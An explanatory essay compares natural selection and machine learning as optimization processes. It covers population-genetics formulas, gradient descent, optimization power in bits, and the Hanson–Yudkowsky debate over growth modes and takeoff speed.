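# Evolution and machine learning compared as optimization processes

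## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Natural selection and machine learning both produce working systems whose parts nobody designed. In natural selection, heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become common over generations. Machine learning is the method behind nearly all current AI systems. Engineers set up a program full of adjustable numbers and run a procedure that changes the numbers until the program does a task well, such as recognising a face or finishing a sentence, instead of writing out rules for the task. In both cases, small changes accumulate in whatever direction raises some score.

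Natural selection explains why organisms fit their surroundings, but how fast they come to fit them is a separate question. Life on Earth consisted of single cells for most of its history, and then most of the major animal body plans appeared within a few tens of millions of years, though natural selection was at work throughout. In *Life's Story Continues* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, argued that natural selection explains evolution but that explaining its speed requires another idea, "optimization velocity", meaning how fast a search is improving its results at a given time. He wrote this during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI might improve. The two questions here are what sets the speed of evolution and whether the answer carries over to machine learning. Answering them requires some terms from biology and computing.

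### Natural selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses Darwin's example of a wolf population. Some wolves have longer legs than others. The longer-legged wolves catch more prey and so raise more young, and the young tend to resemble their parents, so long legs become more common over many generations. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit the advantage. Philosophers have since found unusual cases that meet these conditions without evolution by natural selection, and cases of such evolution that don't meet all three, but the conditions work for the wolves and for most of what follows.

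The wolves pass on DNA. A gene can exist in several versions, or variants, and a mutation (often a copying error) creates a new one. An organism's genotype is the full set of variants it carries. Fitness is a measure of a genotype's reproductive success. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) shows that biologists define it in more than one way. The simplest definition is the expected number of surviving offspring. Often only the comparison with rivals matters, and biologists then use the selection coefficient, s, which is the relative advantage a variant gives its carriers. If s is 0.03, carriers leave 103 surviving offspring for every 100 that non-carriers leave.

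Luck also matters, since a wolf with excellent legs can still die in a rockfall. Biologists call random change in a variant's frequency "drift", and it happens in every real population. A variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it.

### How often a good mutation spreads, and how long it takes

In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the chance that a single new beneficial mutation escapes extinction. The starting point, as the University of British Columbia's *Rates of Evolution* explains it, is that a mutation dies out only if every copy that its first carrier passes on also dies out. Call the chance of escape P. Haldane assumed a large population of constant size, in which a carrier leaves 1 + s surviving offspring on average and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events. The chance of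 loss then satisfies

1 − P = e^(−(1+s)P)

and when s is small, the solution is close to P = 2s.

A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has about a 6% chance of fixation (solving the equation without the shortcut gives 5.8%). Otherwise it disappears, usually while only a handful of organisms carry it. The result does not depend on population size, as long as the population is large. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations that introduce one variant into a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of s. The outcomes follow the 2s line at small values of s and drop below it as s grows, because no probability can exceed 1. The result also depends on Haldane's assumptions. The chance rises to about 2(s + r) in a population growing at a rate r, and it falls where luck makes family sizes very unequal.

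Similar arithmetic gives the time to fixation. Each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s. One carrier among N organisms starts at a ratio of about 1 to N, and fixation is close when the ratio reaches N to 1, so it has to grow by a factor of N². That takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where ln is the natural logarithm. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) applies this to a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000 and gets 768 generations. That would be about 19,000 years at 25 years a generation, or under eleven days for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes.

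The formula somewhat overestimates the number of generations. A variant that survives its first generations has usually had a lucky start, so it is ahead of the smooth curve the formula assumes. Smith and colleagues give a more accurate formula for organisms with one copy of each gene, 2(ln(sN) + 0.577)/s, which reduces the estimate from 768 generations to about 572. The table compares the two formulas for the three cases in Yudkowsky's essay.

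| Population (N) | Advantage (s) | Chance of fixation, 2s | Generations, 2 ln(N)/s | Generations, closer formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 6% | 768 | 572 |
| 500,000 | 0.03 | 6% | 875 | 680 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2% | 2,763 | 1,958 |

These are averages, and Charlesworth (2019), in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, found that the time can vary substantially from one mutation to the next even in very large populations. But the orders of magnitude are solid enough to show that population size affects the wait for a mutation much more than its spread. Multiplying the population by five adds only about a hundred generations to the spread. At the copying error rate in Yudkowsky's essay, one in a hundred million per DNA letter per generation, a particular error occurs about once in 1,000 generations in a population of 100,000. Each occurrence has a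 6% chance of fixing, so the average wait for one that does is nearly 17,000 generations, more than twenty times as long as the spread. In a population of a million, the wait falls to about 1,700 generations.

Some adaptations need several mutations that are useful only together, and the delays for each mutation add up. Suppose variant B gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that carry variant A. While 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. In practice, B is unlikely to spread until A is common.

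### The fitness landscape

Both formulas take s as given. Its value depends on which mutations lie one step away from the present genotype and how they affect fitness. The standard picture of this is the fitness landscape, which goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes it as a map on which location stands for genotype and elevation for fitness. A mutation is a step on the map, and selection tends to move a population uphill. Most steps are level or slightly downhill, since most mutations are neutral or mildly harmful and few are beneficial.

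A local peak is a genotype whose neighbours, one mutation away, are all less fit. A population on a local peak cannot improve by single mutations, even if a much higher peak exists elsewhere. How often populations get stuck this way in nature is hard to guess from the picture of a landscape, because a real landscape has a dimension for every position in the DNA, and a path blocked in one direction may be open in another. Li and colleagues describe a laboratory map of one enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli*, covering more than 260,000 genotypes. The map has many local peaks, but many uphill routes lead to the highest one without crossing a deep valley.

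### Gradient descent and evolutionary algorithms

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and they usually start random. A loss function scores how wrong the network's outputs are on examples with known answers. Training is the search for parameters that give a low score, or loss.

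The usual training method is gradient descent. Boston University's lecture notes *Neural Networks I* compare it to descending a mountain in fog by finding the steepest way down, taking a few steps in that direction, and repeating. The notes follow one step through a toy network with four parameters, whose values are 1, 0.5, −2 and 1. For a certain input the right answer is 0, but the network outputs −2, for a loss of 2. The gradient lists how strongly the loss responds to each parameter, here 4, 4, −3 and −2. A positive entry means that raising the parameter increases the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of each entry, here 0.05 times the entry, from the corresponding parameter, which gives 0.8, 0.3, −1.85 and 1.1. The output is now −0.935 and the loss 0.437. Training a real model repeats this step many times.

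Backpropagation computes the whole gradient using a small constant multiple of the computation needed for one run of the network, however many parameters there are. It does this by applying the chain rule of calculus backward through the network's arithmetic. Nudging each parameter separately and measuring the change in the loss would take at least one run per parameter, and large models have billions of parameters. Engineers reduce the computation further by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

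Other methods try out candidates and compare their scores without ever computing a gradient. Evolutionary algorithms are the family of such methods that imitates biology, and *Beyond Speedups* (2026) describes their common cycle: create a population of candidate solutions, score each one, produce new candidates by mutating or recombining the old ones, keep the better ones, and repeat. Since the cycle needs only scores, it works even when nobody can write down how the score depends on the parameters.

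On the toy network, such an algorithm might try one copy with the first parameter lowered to 0.9 and another with it raised to 1.1. The losses are 1.62 and 2.42, so the algorithm keeps the first copy and discards the second. This lowers the loss, but the two trials give no information about the other three parameters, whereas the gradient covered all four at once. A related method, the evolution strategy, changes all the parameters of many copies at random and then moves the original toward the copies that scored better. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) finds that methods without gradients generally need more trials and converge more slowly, especially when there are many parameters, though recent versions have matched backpropagation on some neural networks.

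### Optimization, measured in bits

Selection raises fitness, and training lowers loss. Both are "optimization processes", meaning processes that reliably produce outcomes that rank high by some criterion and would be very improbable by chance. The criterion need not be anybody's goal. Engineers choose a network's loss function, but nobody chose reproductive success as the criterion for wolves.

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) proposes a way to measure how much an optimization process has achieved. The measure starts from the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process produced, which is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Optimization power is that chance converted to bits, with one bit for each halving. A one-in-two outcome is one bit, and a one-in-a-million outcome is about 20 bits.

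Each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters, so there are 4²⁰ possible sequences of 20 letters, or about 1.1 trillion. Suppose that exactly one of them does some job. A process that reliably finds it has hit a target of about one in a trillion, which is 40 bits, or two for each letter. By the same measure, reaching the best of the 260,000 genotypes on the *E. coli* map counts as 18 bits.

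The number of bits depends on which outcomes count as possible and how they are ranked, and outside simple cases neither is obvious. It also doesn't measure the time or resources a search used, so any claim about speed has to include one of these too. A machine that tested all 1.1 trillion sequences in turn would find the right one and score the same 40 bits as a process that found it in a hundred trials.

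### Object level and meta level

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky distinguishes the object level, which is the things being improved, from the meta level, which is the process that improves them. For example, a cat, with its eyes, claws and reflexes, belongs to the object level. The meta level is the far simpler cycle that produced the cat, in which organisms mutate and reproduce, and selection removes some and keeps others.

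Nearly all evolved traits change only the object level. Better night vision improves the cat but leaves the evolutionary cycle unchanged. A cat's brain also learns, but what it learns is lost when the cat dies, so it does not accumulate across generations. Sexual reproduction is the standard exception. It evolved like any other trait, but it changed how evolution works by combining variants that arose in different lineages.

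In machine learning, the trained model is at the object level and the training algorithm is at the meta level. A step of gradient descent changes the model's parameters but not the rule for taking the next step. If a trained model helps to write a better training algorithm, a gain at the object level has fed back into the search itself. Yudkowsky calls this recursion, and he and Hanson were arguing about this possibility.

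## The conceptual argument: Yudkowsky's search speed against Hanson's growth modes

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI in a series of 2008 blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They spent much of the debate on the past, which Yudkowsky hoped would be easier to settle. They agreed on most of the events: the first cells, the first animals, humans, farming, and industry. But they disagreed about what to measure. Hanson looked at how fast populations and economies grew, while Yudkowsky looked at how fast a search was finding better designs. In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky argued that anyone who leaves out the search will see only "mysterious unexplained progress modes" that change now and then.

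In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, Earth's first self-copying molecules have multiplied to a few tons, and someone replaces them all with a few dozen modern cells. The total mass of life falls sharply, but by his measure life has jumped ahead by billions of years. The cells contain the results of all the evolutionary search in between, and they will soon make up the lost mass by dividing.

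### Slope, resources and efficiency

Yudkowsky breaks the speed of a search into three factors. Slope is how good the nearby options are and how easy they are to find. Resources are what the search can use, such as the number of organisms in a population or the computing power available to a program. Efficiency is how much searching each unit of resources allows, which depends on how the search works.

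An ordinary adaptation can affect these factors indirectly. If a mutation lets a grazing animal get more food from the same grass, the land can support more animals, and more animals produce more mutations each generation. A mutation that improves the animal can therefore also give the search more resources.

Yudkowsky's *Life's Story Continues* applies the three factors to the history of life. He argues that cells mostly raised the slope. Molecules inside a membrane survive or perish together, so a molecule that does useful chemistry helps its own group rather than unrelated molecules nearby. This increases the benefit of useful changes and opens up a large range of designs in which different molecules do different jobs. DNA opened another range by separating the storage of instructions from chemical work, so the molecule that stores them no longer needs a chemically useful shape. DNA also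 copies more accurately, so genomes could hold more information. Sex changed the search itself by adding recombination to mutation and selection. In multicellular animals, genetically identical cells specialise as muscle, nerve or gut, which opened up a huge range of bodies but left selection working as before.

Yudkowsky dismissed two other events as unimportant: the first bacteria that grew in filaments and the first single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). A commenter on the essay disagreed about the eukaryotes, citing 2010 work by Nick Lane and William Martin, who argued that mitochondria gave eukaryotes enough energy to run much larger genomes. If so, an event Yudkowsky dismissed greatly widened the search. Another commenter asked how Yudkowsky knew the "real point" of the cell boundary, since enclosing chemicals in a small space also makes reactions faster.

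Yudkowsky next turns to human brains, which he treats as far more efficient at search than natural selection. Selection tests a design through whether the organisms that have it reproduce. A person can look at a few designs, work out why some succeed, and skip to one that nobody has tried. Once humans had language, what they learned also accumulated across generations, so the search no longer depended on genes.

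Farming, by contrast, was an ordinary discovery. Someone noticed that sown seeds grow and told the neighbours. It affected the search by making it possible to feed a population a hundred times larger. Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as many ideas, especially before writing. He put more weight on farming's later effects. Surplus food supported full-time specialists, and settled trade led to debt records and then to writing.

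Changes to the search itself are rare in this history. Yudkowsky's explanation is that natural selection cannot favour a trait for benefits that arrive a thousand generations later. The trait has to help its carriers within a few generations or it disappears. This is why "sex speeds up evolution" does not explain how sex evolved. (A commenter replied that the long-term and short-term benefits can coincide, since offspring that differ from their parents may escape their parents' parasites straight away.) Because changes to the search are rare, most changes of pace in the record should come from slope.

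### Four ways for progress to speed up

Three days later, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky described several ways progress can accelerate. They matter for the argument because only some of them involve a change in the search.

In a cascade, one improvement puts the next within reach. Yudkowsky's example is the human line after it split from the chimpanzees. Perhaps apes that were good at predicting each other became better at thinking about themselves, which made language possible, and then politics, which rewarded cleverness even more. He calls this a guess and says the fossils don't show what happened in what order. Natural selection could have searched at the same pace throughout such a sequence, with each improvement leading to another.

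A cycle repeats the same step and feeds the output back in as input. The example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports stadium in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. Fermi had calculated that the reactor would pass this threshold between the 56th and 57th layers, and with 57 layers in place the average reached 1.0006. The neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000. At an average of 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. So a cycle can produce an abrupt change even though nothing in it changes by more than a fraction of a percent.

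*Recursion, Magic*, the next essay in the series, gives an example of a cycle that falls short of the threshold. Compilers translate programs into machine code, and some also make that code run faster. If such a compiler speeds itself up by 20%, and the extra speed leads to a further gain of 4%, then 0.8%, and so on, the total gain levels off at 25%.

An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. The closest equivalent in biology is the ribosome, the machine in every cell that assembles proteins from genetic instructions. It can build far more kinds of protein than cells were making when the ribosome evolved, so each later protein needed a new sequence but no new machinery. Hanson pointed out that insights differ enormously in scope. He expected most of them to help with only a few problems, and very few to help with a large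 number.

The remaining way is to change how the search works, as sex did. All four can look the same in the historical record, since a burst of new forms might follow either a change in the search or an ordinary innovation that happened to open up a rich neighbourhood. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an innovation can have a huge effect without changing the search, and that progress can even accelerate exponentially without such a change if each improvement creates more opportunities for others.

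### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's account starts from 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, which he assembled in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). The estimates go back to two million BC, and nearly all of that period has no economic statistics. Hanson adapted a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had worked out the early values from population estimates by assuming that most people lived close to subsistence.

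Hanson then asked whether a few periods of steady exponential growth could reproduce the whole series. He combined the periods with a formula that lets a new one take over suddenly or gradually. If x and y are the outputs of an old and a new economy, total output is

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. When a is large, the total switches abruptly to whichever term is bigger, and when a is close to 0, the changeover is very slow. Hanson's best fit had three modes, with a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He interpreted this to mean that farming replaced hunting, since the two compete for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other grow. For comparison, he added a fourth, older trend, the growth of the largest animals' brains.

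| What grew | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous row | Doublings so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | over 9.2 |

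The similarity between the rows struck Hanson. Each mode grew 100 to 250 times faster than the one before, and each of the older economic modes lasted for eight or nine doublings. Hanson's later essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* concludes that most big changes are part of an existing mode and leave the growth rate alone, with only a few exceptions. If there is another new mode and it resembles the earlier ones, its doubling time should be 6.3 years divided by 144, 152 or 246, which is between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. These figures come from the May 2000 version. Hanson's December 2000 revision gives a doubling time measured in days.

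As a possible cause of the growth curve, the paper suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size or density. Hanson suggested that the important novelty in the industrial mode was a network of specialists who share what they learn. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. That is roughly what one would expect if a fast-growing new economy had started inside a slow old one.

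Hanson grouped brains, farming, industry and future AI together because each speeds up growth. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes the same causes lie behind all of them. In the posts that he and Hanson collected, he compares two ways of predicting that Socrates will die of hemlock. One can observe that other people who drank it died, or one can know what the poison does to nerves and muscles. If Socrates' body were unlike any seen before, knowing how the poison works would still help predict the outcome, but the earlier deaths might not.

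Hanson replied that all reasoning about new things relies on concepts from old ones, and that his concepts came from growth economics, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades. This defends growth economics well but his growth modes less well, because his own paper says that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modelled history as a sequence of exponential modes before. Although he gave precise numbers for the pattern, he put the chance that it would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

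### Hanson's test and Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson had tried to test Yudkowsky's view some months earlier, in June 2008, after *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* appeared. In his post *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, he reads that essay as ranking the causes of past accelerations. New kinds of search (natural selection and human culture) should have caused the largest ones. Improvements to an existing search, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should have caused smaller ones, and everything else should have mattered less.

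He compared the ranking with five events that stand out in the fossil record:

- the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago
- filamentous bacteria, 3.5 billion
- single-celled eukaryotes, 1.8 billion
- sexual eukaryotes, 1.1 billion
- multicellular animals, 0.6 billion

Perhaps two of these, cells and sex, improved the search. None was a new kind of search, and the arrival of human culture is far less noticeable in the fossil record than any of them. Hanson was right to claim only that the data "doesn't strongly support" the ranking, because the list shows which events left conspicuous fossils, not how much each one sped up adaptation. The classification of the oldest item is also debatable, because the first known cells are among the earliest signs of natural selection.

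Hanson's more recent evidence was better. The jumps in growth at the start of hunting, farming and industry were about the same size, whereas the ranking implies that the first should be much larger. The causes don't match well either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. Hanson thought it more likely that farming began because people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He also noted that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

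Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had read too much into the essay. He hadn't been thinking of farming when he wrote it, and he agreed that farming led to writing, not the other way round. His longer reply, *Observing Optimization*, argued that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. It gave the example of a new kind of wolf that burns 10% more energy and is 20% better at hunting. The new wolf outcompetes and replaces the old kind. But the supply of rabbits hasn't changed and each wolf now eats more, so the wolf population shrinks even though adaptation has advanced.

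Complexity is no better as a measure. The biologist George Williams had pointed out that the "simple" liver fluke goes through a swimming larva, several forms inside a snail, a dormant stage on a blade of grass and an adult in a sheep, so it is hard to say that a frog is more advanced. Yudkowsky proposed measuring how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He expected sex to have increased the speed and number of such replacements, but he thought that predicting anything about fossils would take much more argument. Sex might even reduce the number of new species, since interbreeding helps keep a population from splitting.

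The wolf example is correct and shows that population growth can fail to reflect adaptation. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his concepts to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to, or he had no reason to be confident in them. He also asked why anyone should worry that a future change in the search would cause a speed-up if past changes had not coincided with past speed-ups.

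Yudkowsky said that how closely a theory must fit the data depends on the question. Forecasting a doubling time requires a close fit, but asking whether there should be rabbit fossils in the Precambrian does not. The distinction is reasonable, but one of the questions he listed as easy was whether AI progress would fall in the narrow range that allows a gradual takeoff, and it is hard to see how a theory with three unmeasured factors could settle that. After *Life's Story Continues*, Hanson agreed that changes to the search may be bigger than other innovations on average, but added that much else also matters, including how much new territory an innovation opens up.

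### The three factors as population genetics

For natural selection, at least, the factors correspond to things that biologists can measure. Let U be the chance that a newborn organism carries a new beneficial mutation, with N and s standing for population size and advantage as before. Each generation produces N × U beneficial mutations. A fraction 2s of them reach fixation, by Haldane's result, and each of those raises fitness by s. So fitness rises per generation by about

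N × U × 2s × s = 2NUs²

Suppose a population of 100,000 could gain a 3% advantage from any of ten different single-letter changes. With one copying error per hundred million letters, one of the ten appears about every 100 generations. About six in a hundred of these spread through the whole population, so it gains a 3% advantage about every 1,700 generations. Doubling the population doubles the speed. Doubling the advantage to 6% quadruples it, because twice as many mutations survive and each gives twice the advantage.

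N represents the resources, and U and s together describe the slope. The formula is more specific than the word "slope" because it shows that the size of the available improvements matters more than their number. If nine of the ten mutations gave a 1% advantage and the tenth gave 10%, the tenth would account for 92% of the expected progress.

Efficiency becomes relevant in larger populations. In the population of 100,000, successful mutations start about 1,700 generations apart and take fewer than 600 to spread, so they seldom overlap. In a population of a million, a new one starts every 170 generations and takes more than 700 to spread, so several spread at once. If the organisms reproduce asexually, two beneficial mutations that arose in different lineages cannot end up in the same organism, and one lineage eventually displaces the other. This is called clonal interference, and it makes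 the population improve more slowly than the formula predicts. Recombination can bring the two mutations together in one organism, so that neither is lost. Yudkowsky's guess that speed rises with the logarithm of population size fits the larger population better than the smaller one, where speed rises in direct proportion to population size.

Several predictions follow from this. Sex should speed up adaptation more in large populations than in small ones. Adding organisms should speed up adaptation a lot when beneficial mutations are rare and much less when they are common. A population that has used up its large improvements should adapt more slowly even if nothing else about it changes. Biologists can test all of these predictions in a laboratory by setting N, estimating U and s separately, and checking whether the population adapts at the expected speed.

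The formula also shows a weakness in Yudkowsky's proposed measure. Once a variant has appeared and escaped early loss, the time it takes to replace its rival depends mostly on s. Sex does little to shorten that time. It mainly affects how many replacements can happen at once, so counting replacements per thousand generations would be a better measure.

The factors sometimes overlap. More accurate copying, as with DNA, produces fewer beneficial mutations per generation but allows a longer genome, in which more kinds of improvement are possible. That could count as a change in either slope or efficiency. Yudkowsky noticed this when discussing DNA and joked that his abstractions were already breaking down.

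The larger difficulty is with events that nobody can rerun. There are no estimates of U or s for the ancestors of the first animals, so we can only infer how steep the slope was from how quickly animals diversified. Yudkowsky's account of the human line has the same problem. He says the brain evolved fast because it came to a stretch of good options, but his evidence for the good options is that the brain evolved fast. He concedes that predicting what will cascade "seems like a very difficult sort of problem." In cases like these, the optimization vocabulary can describe what happened, but it would have described the opposite outcome just as well.

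So the claim that without optimization there are only unexplained modes is too strong. Population geneticists were calculating the speed of adaptation long before 2008, and for genes their quantities are more precise than Yudkowsky's. His terms apply more widely, because slope, resources and efficiency can also describe a search that has no genes, such as science or the training of a neural network. The formula also takes N, U and s as given, whereas Yudkowsky asks whether the products of the search go on to change them.

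### Do the growth modes fit the economic data?

Hanson's regularity is based on only three speed-ups. One of them, the step from brain size to the hunting economy, compares two different things, as he acknowledges. The hunting rate depends on two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, ten thousand people and half a million. Hanson used these estimates because he distrusted the older figures in De Long's series. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* mentions his complaint, but it found De Long's estimates plausible, and its conclusions did not depend on the disputed figures.

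The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. Hanson tried a plain sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the three-mode version he preferred, so the two fit the data almost equally well. But the speed-ups from one mode to the next are uneven in the four-mode version, so the same reasoning puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

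Hanson's preferred fit, the three-mode version, implied an acceleration that has not happened in the two decades since then. It puts the economy halfway from farming to industry in 2020, when the formula makes the growth rate the average of the two modes' rates. That gives a doubling time of about 12.5 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which took about 19 years.

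The main rival to the growth modes is a single curve that accelerates all the time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues proposed that the human population grows according to

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is the size of the population and s is now just a constant. If B is 0, this is ordinary exponential growth. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as y does, and each doubling takes less time than the last. The doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total, at which point y is infinite. Von Foerster's team calculated that this would happen on Friday, 13 November 2026. By the time Roodman wrote, though, population growth had slowed to about 1% a year.

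Hanson had considered such a curve and rejected it. The best one he found missed his data by 10% on average and went to infinity in 2004. His own models should be expected to fit better, however, because they have eight adjustable numbers and the curve has at most three. Roodman tested the accelerating curve more fairly by adding random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects everything afterwards. He fitted this model to world product since 10,000 BC and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output makes the next one take about two-thirds as long. Most of the historical data fall close to the middle of the range that the model predicts, and on his graph the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as gentle waves along a straight line.

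In the same model, output also becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median date. Since infinite output conflicts with physics, Roodman takes this only as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He points out that standard economic models produce steady growth only if economists assume it, while acceleration arises easily because more people have more ideas, which raise output, which supports more people. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a cycle that works through resources, and if it explains the whole curve, there are no separate growth modes to explain.

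Good fits alone can't decide between the two pictures. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a simple accelerating curve accounts for 99.6% of the variation in world GDP from AD 1 to 1973, and that a steeper one fits even better. But almost any sharply rising curve fits such a series well, because the large recent values make up most of the variation. The data also stop in 1973. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examined the idea that growth kept speeding up from the start of farming until the 20th century, and started a long argument about it. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* favored continuous acceleration, but called the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)."

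Newer work questions whether growth within a mode is exponential. It concerns productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If productivity is 100 and rises by 2 a year, exponential growth would mean that it rises by 4 a year once it reaches 200. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that it keeps rising by about 2 a year. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found the same across countries and periods, even when the analysis started with the odds set against that result. It also found that additive growth gives useful long-term forecasts of productivity and exponential growth does not.

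This doesn't refute Hanson directly, since total output can still grow exponentially if population and capital do. It also partly fits his picture, because Philippon finds that the yearly increment stayed constant for long periods and stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. But Philippon finds three steps where Hanson's preferred model has one transition, and growth between them is linear rather than exponential. Yudkowsky's three factors can easily accommodate the result. Roodman cites evidence that the returns to research spending have fallen over the past century, so one could say that resources grew while the slope flattened. But nobody used the factors to predict the result, and if productivity had grown exponentially, one could have said that the slope had not flattened.

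## Theory: measuring what selection achieves, and its limits in bits

The formula 2NUs² assumes that natural selection raises fitness. R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics, stated the classic version of this idea in 1930, which is that the rate at which fitness increases equals the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1.1 and the other half 0.9, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.01. After one generation, the fitter kind makes up 55% of the population, and the mean has risen to 1.01.

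Mean fitness can also fall under selection. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post that connects several classic results about selection, points out that Fisher's theorem covers only selection's direct effect, in a constant environment. But organisms are part of each other's environment. Suppose some microbes release an enzyme that digests food for everyone nearby. Releasing it lowers a microbe's fitness by 0.1, and every microbe gains 0.3 times the share of the population that releases it. Cheats that release nothing are always 0.1 fitter, so they take over, and mean fitness drops from 1.2 to 1. When half the population releases the enzyme, selection directly raises mean fitness by 0.0023 in one generation, as the theorem predicts, but the loss of enzyme lowers everyone's fitness by 0.0068.

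Selection also doesn't guarantee progress in a broader sense. George Williams, who made the point about the liver fluke, argued in 1966 that later animals are not generally more advanced than earlier ones. Yudkowsky agreed, and saw no reason to think a dog is more complex than a dinosaur.

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that biologists tended to divide an organism into traits and then think up a use for each one. But some traits are by-products. Gould and Lewontin compared them to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. The spandrels are there because of the arches, though mosaics fill them so neatly that the building might seem to have been designed around them. Anyone who credits selection with every feature of an organism will therefore overestimate what selection has achieved.

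The biologist Alan Grafen defended describing selection in terms of maximisation. He used the Price equation, a general identity for how averages change under selection, to link changes in gene frequencies to a model in which each organism chooses the best strategy available to it. One such link is that selection has nothing to act on if every organism already behaves optimally. In 2016 the philosopher Jonathan Birch replied that neither these links nor Fisher's theorem shows that populations move toward the optimum. He suggested looking for conditions under which selection does maximise something, then checking whether they held while a particular trait evolved. The microbe case supports Birch's view because it involves no unusual conditions.

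Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025) give one such conditional result in *Redefining Fitness*. They object that if fitness means reproductive success, then "the fittest reproduce most" explains nothing, and a well-camouflaged butterfly that happens to get eaten counts as unfit. They instead define fitness by how well a type of organism matches the probabilities of different environments. In the long run, the type with the highest average log fitness outcompetes the others. A plant that doubles its numbers in wet years and loses 60% of them in dry years has an average fitness of 1.2, but after one year of each it has only 80% of its original numbers. A plant whose numbers hold steady will replace it. The result is exact only for asexual organisms without mutation or drift. For populations with both mutation and drift, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of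 information in evolution*, describe a quantity that rises over time under certain assumptions. It combines expected log fitness with a penalty for departing from what mutation and drift would produce by themselves.

Selection still counts as an optimization process, because the definition doesn't require it to maximise anything in general.

### What a count of bits depends on

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested counting the possible outcomes, which gives 40 bits for a specific 20-letter DNA sequence. But if a population already has 19 of the letters right, one of the 60 possible single-letter mutations completes the sequence. Measured against those 60 mutations, the same sequence counts as about 6 bits.

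*How to measure optimisation power* raises this problem by pointing out that it is unclear what "a million random tries" means. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of several proposals, makes the baseline explicit as a default distribution, which is what one would expect if the optimizer did nothing. For natural selection, a good candidate is the baseline used by Hledík and colleagues, an imaginary copy of the population with the same mutation and drift but no differences in fitness. They measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of where the population ends up. If selection fixes 100 particular letters and leaves the others to chance, the information is 200 bits.

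The ranking can also be circular. Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Optimization* that gene variant A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. Male side-blotched lizards in California have three mating strategies that beat one another in this way. A population that cycles through them isn't moving up any ranking, however strong the selection at each step.

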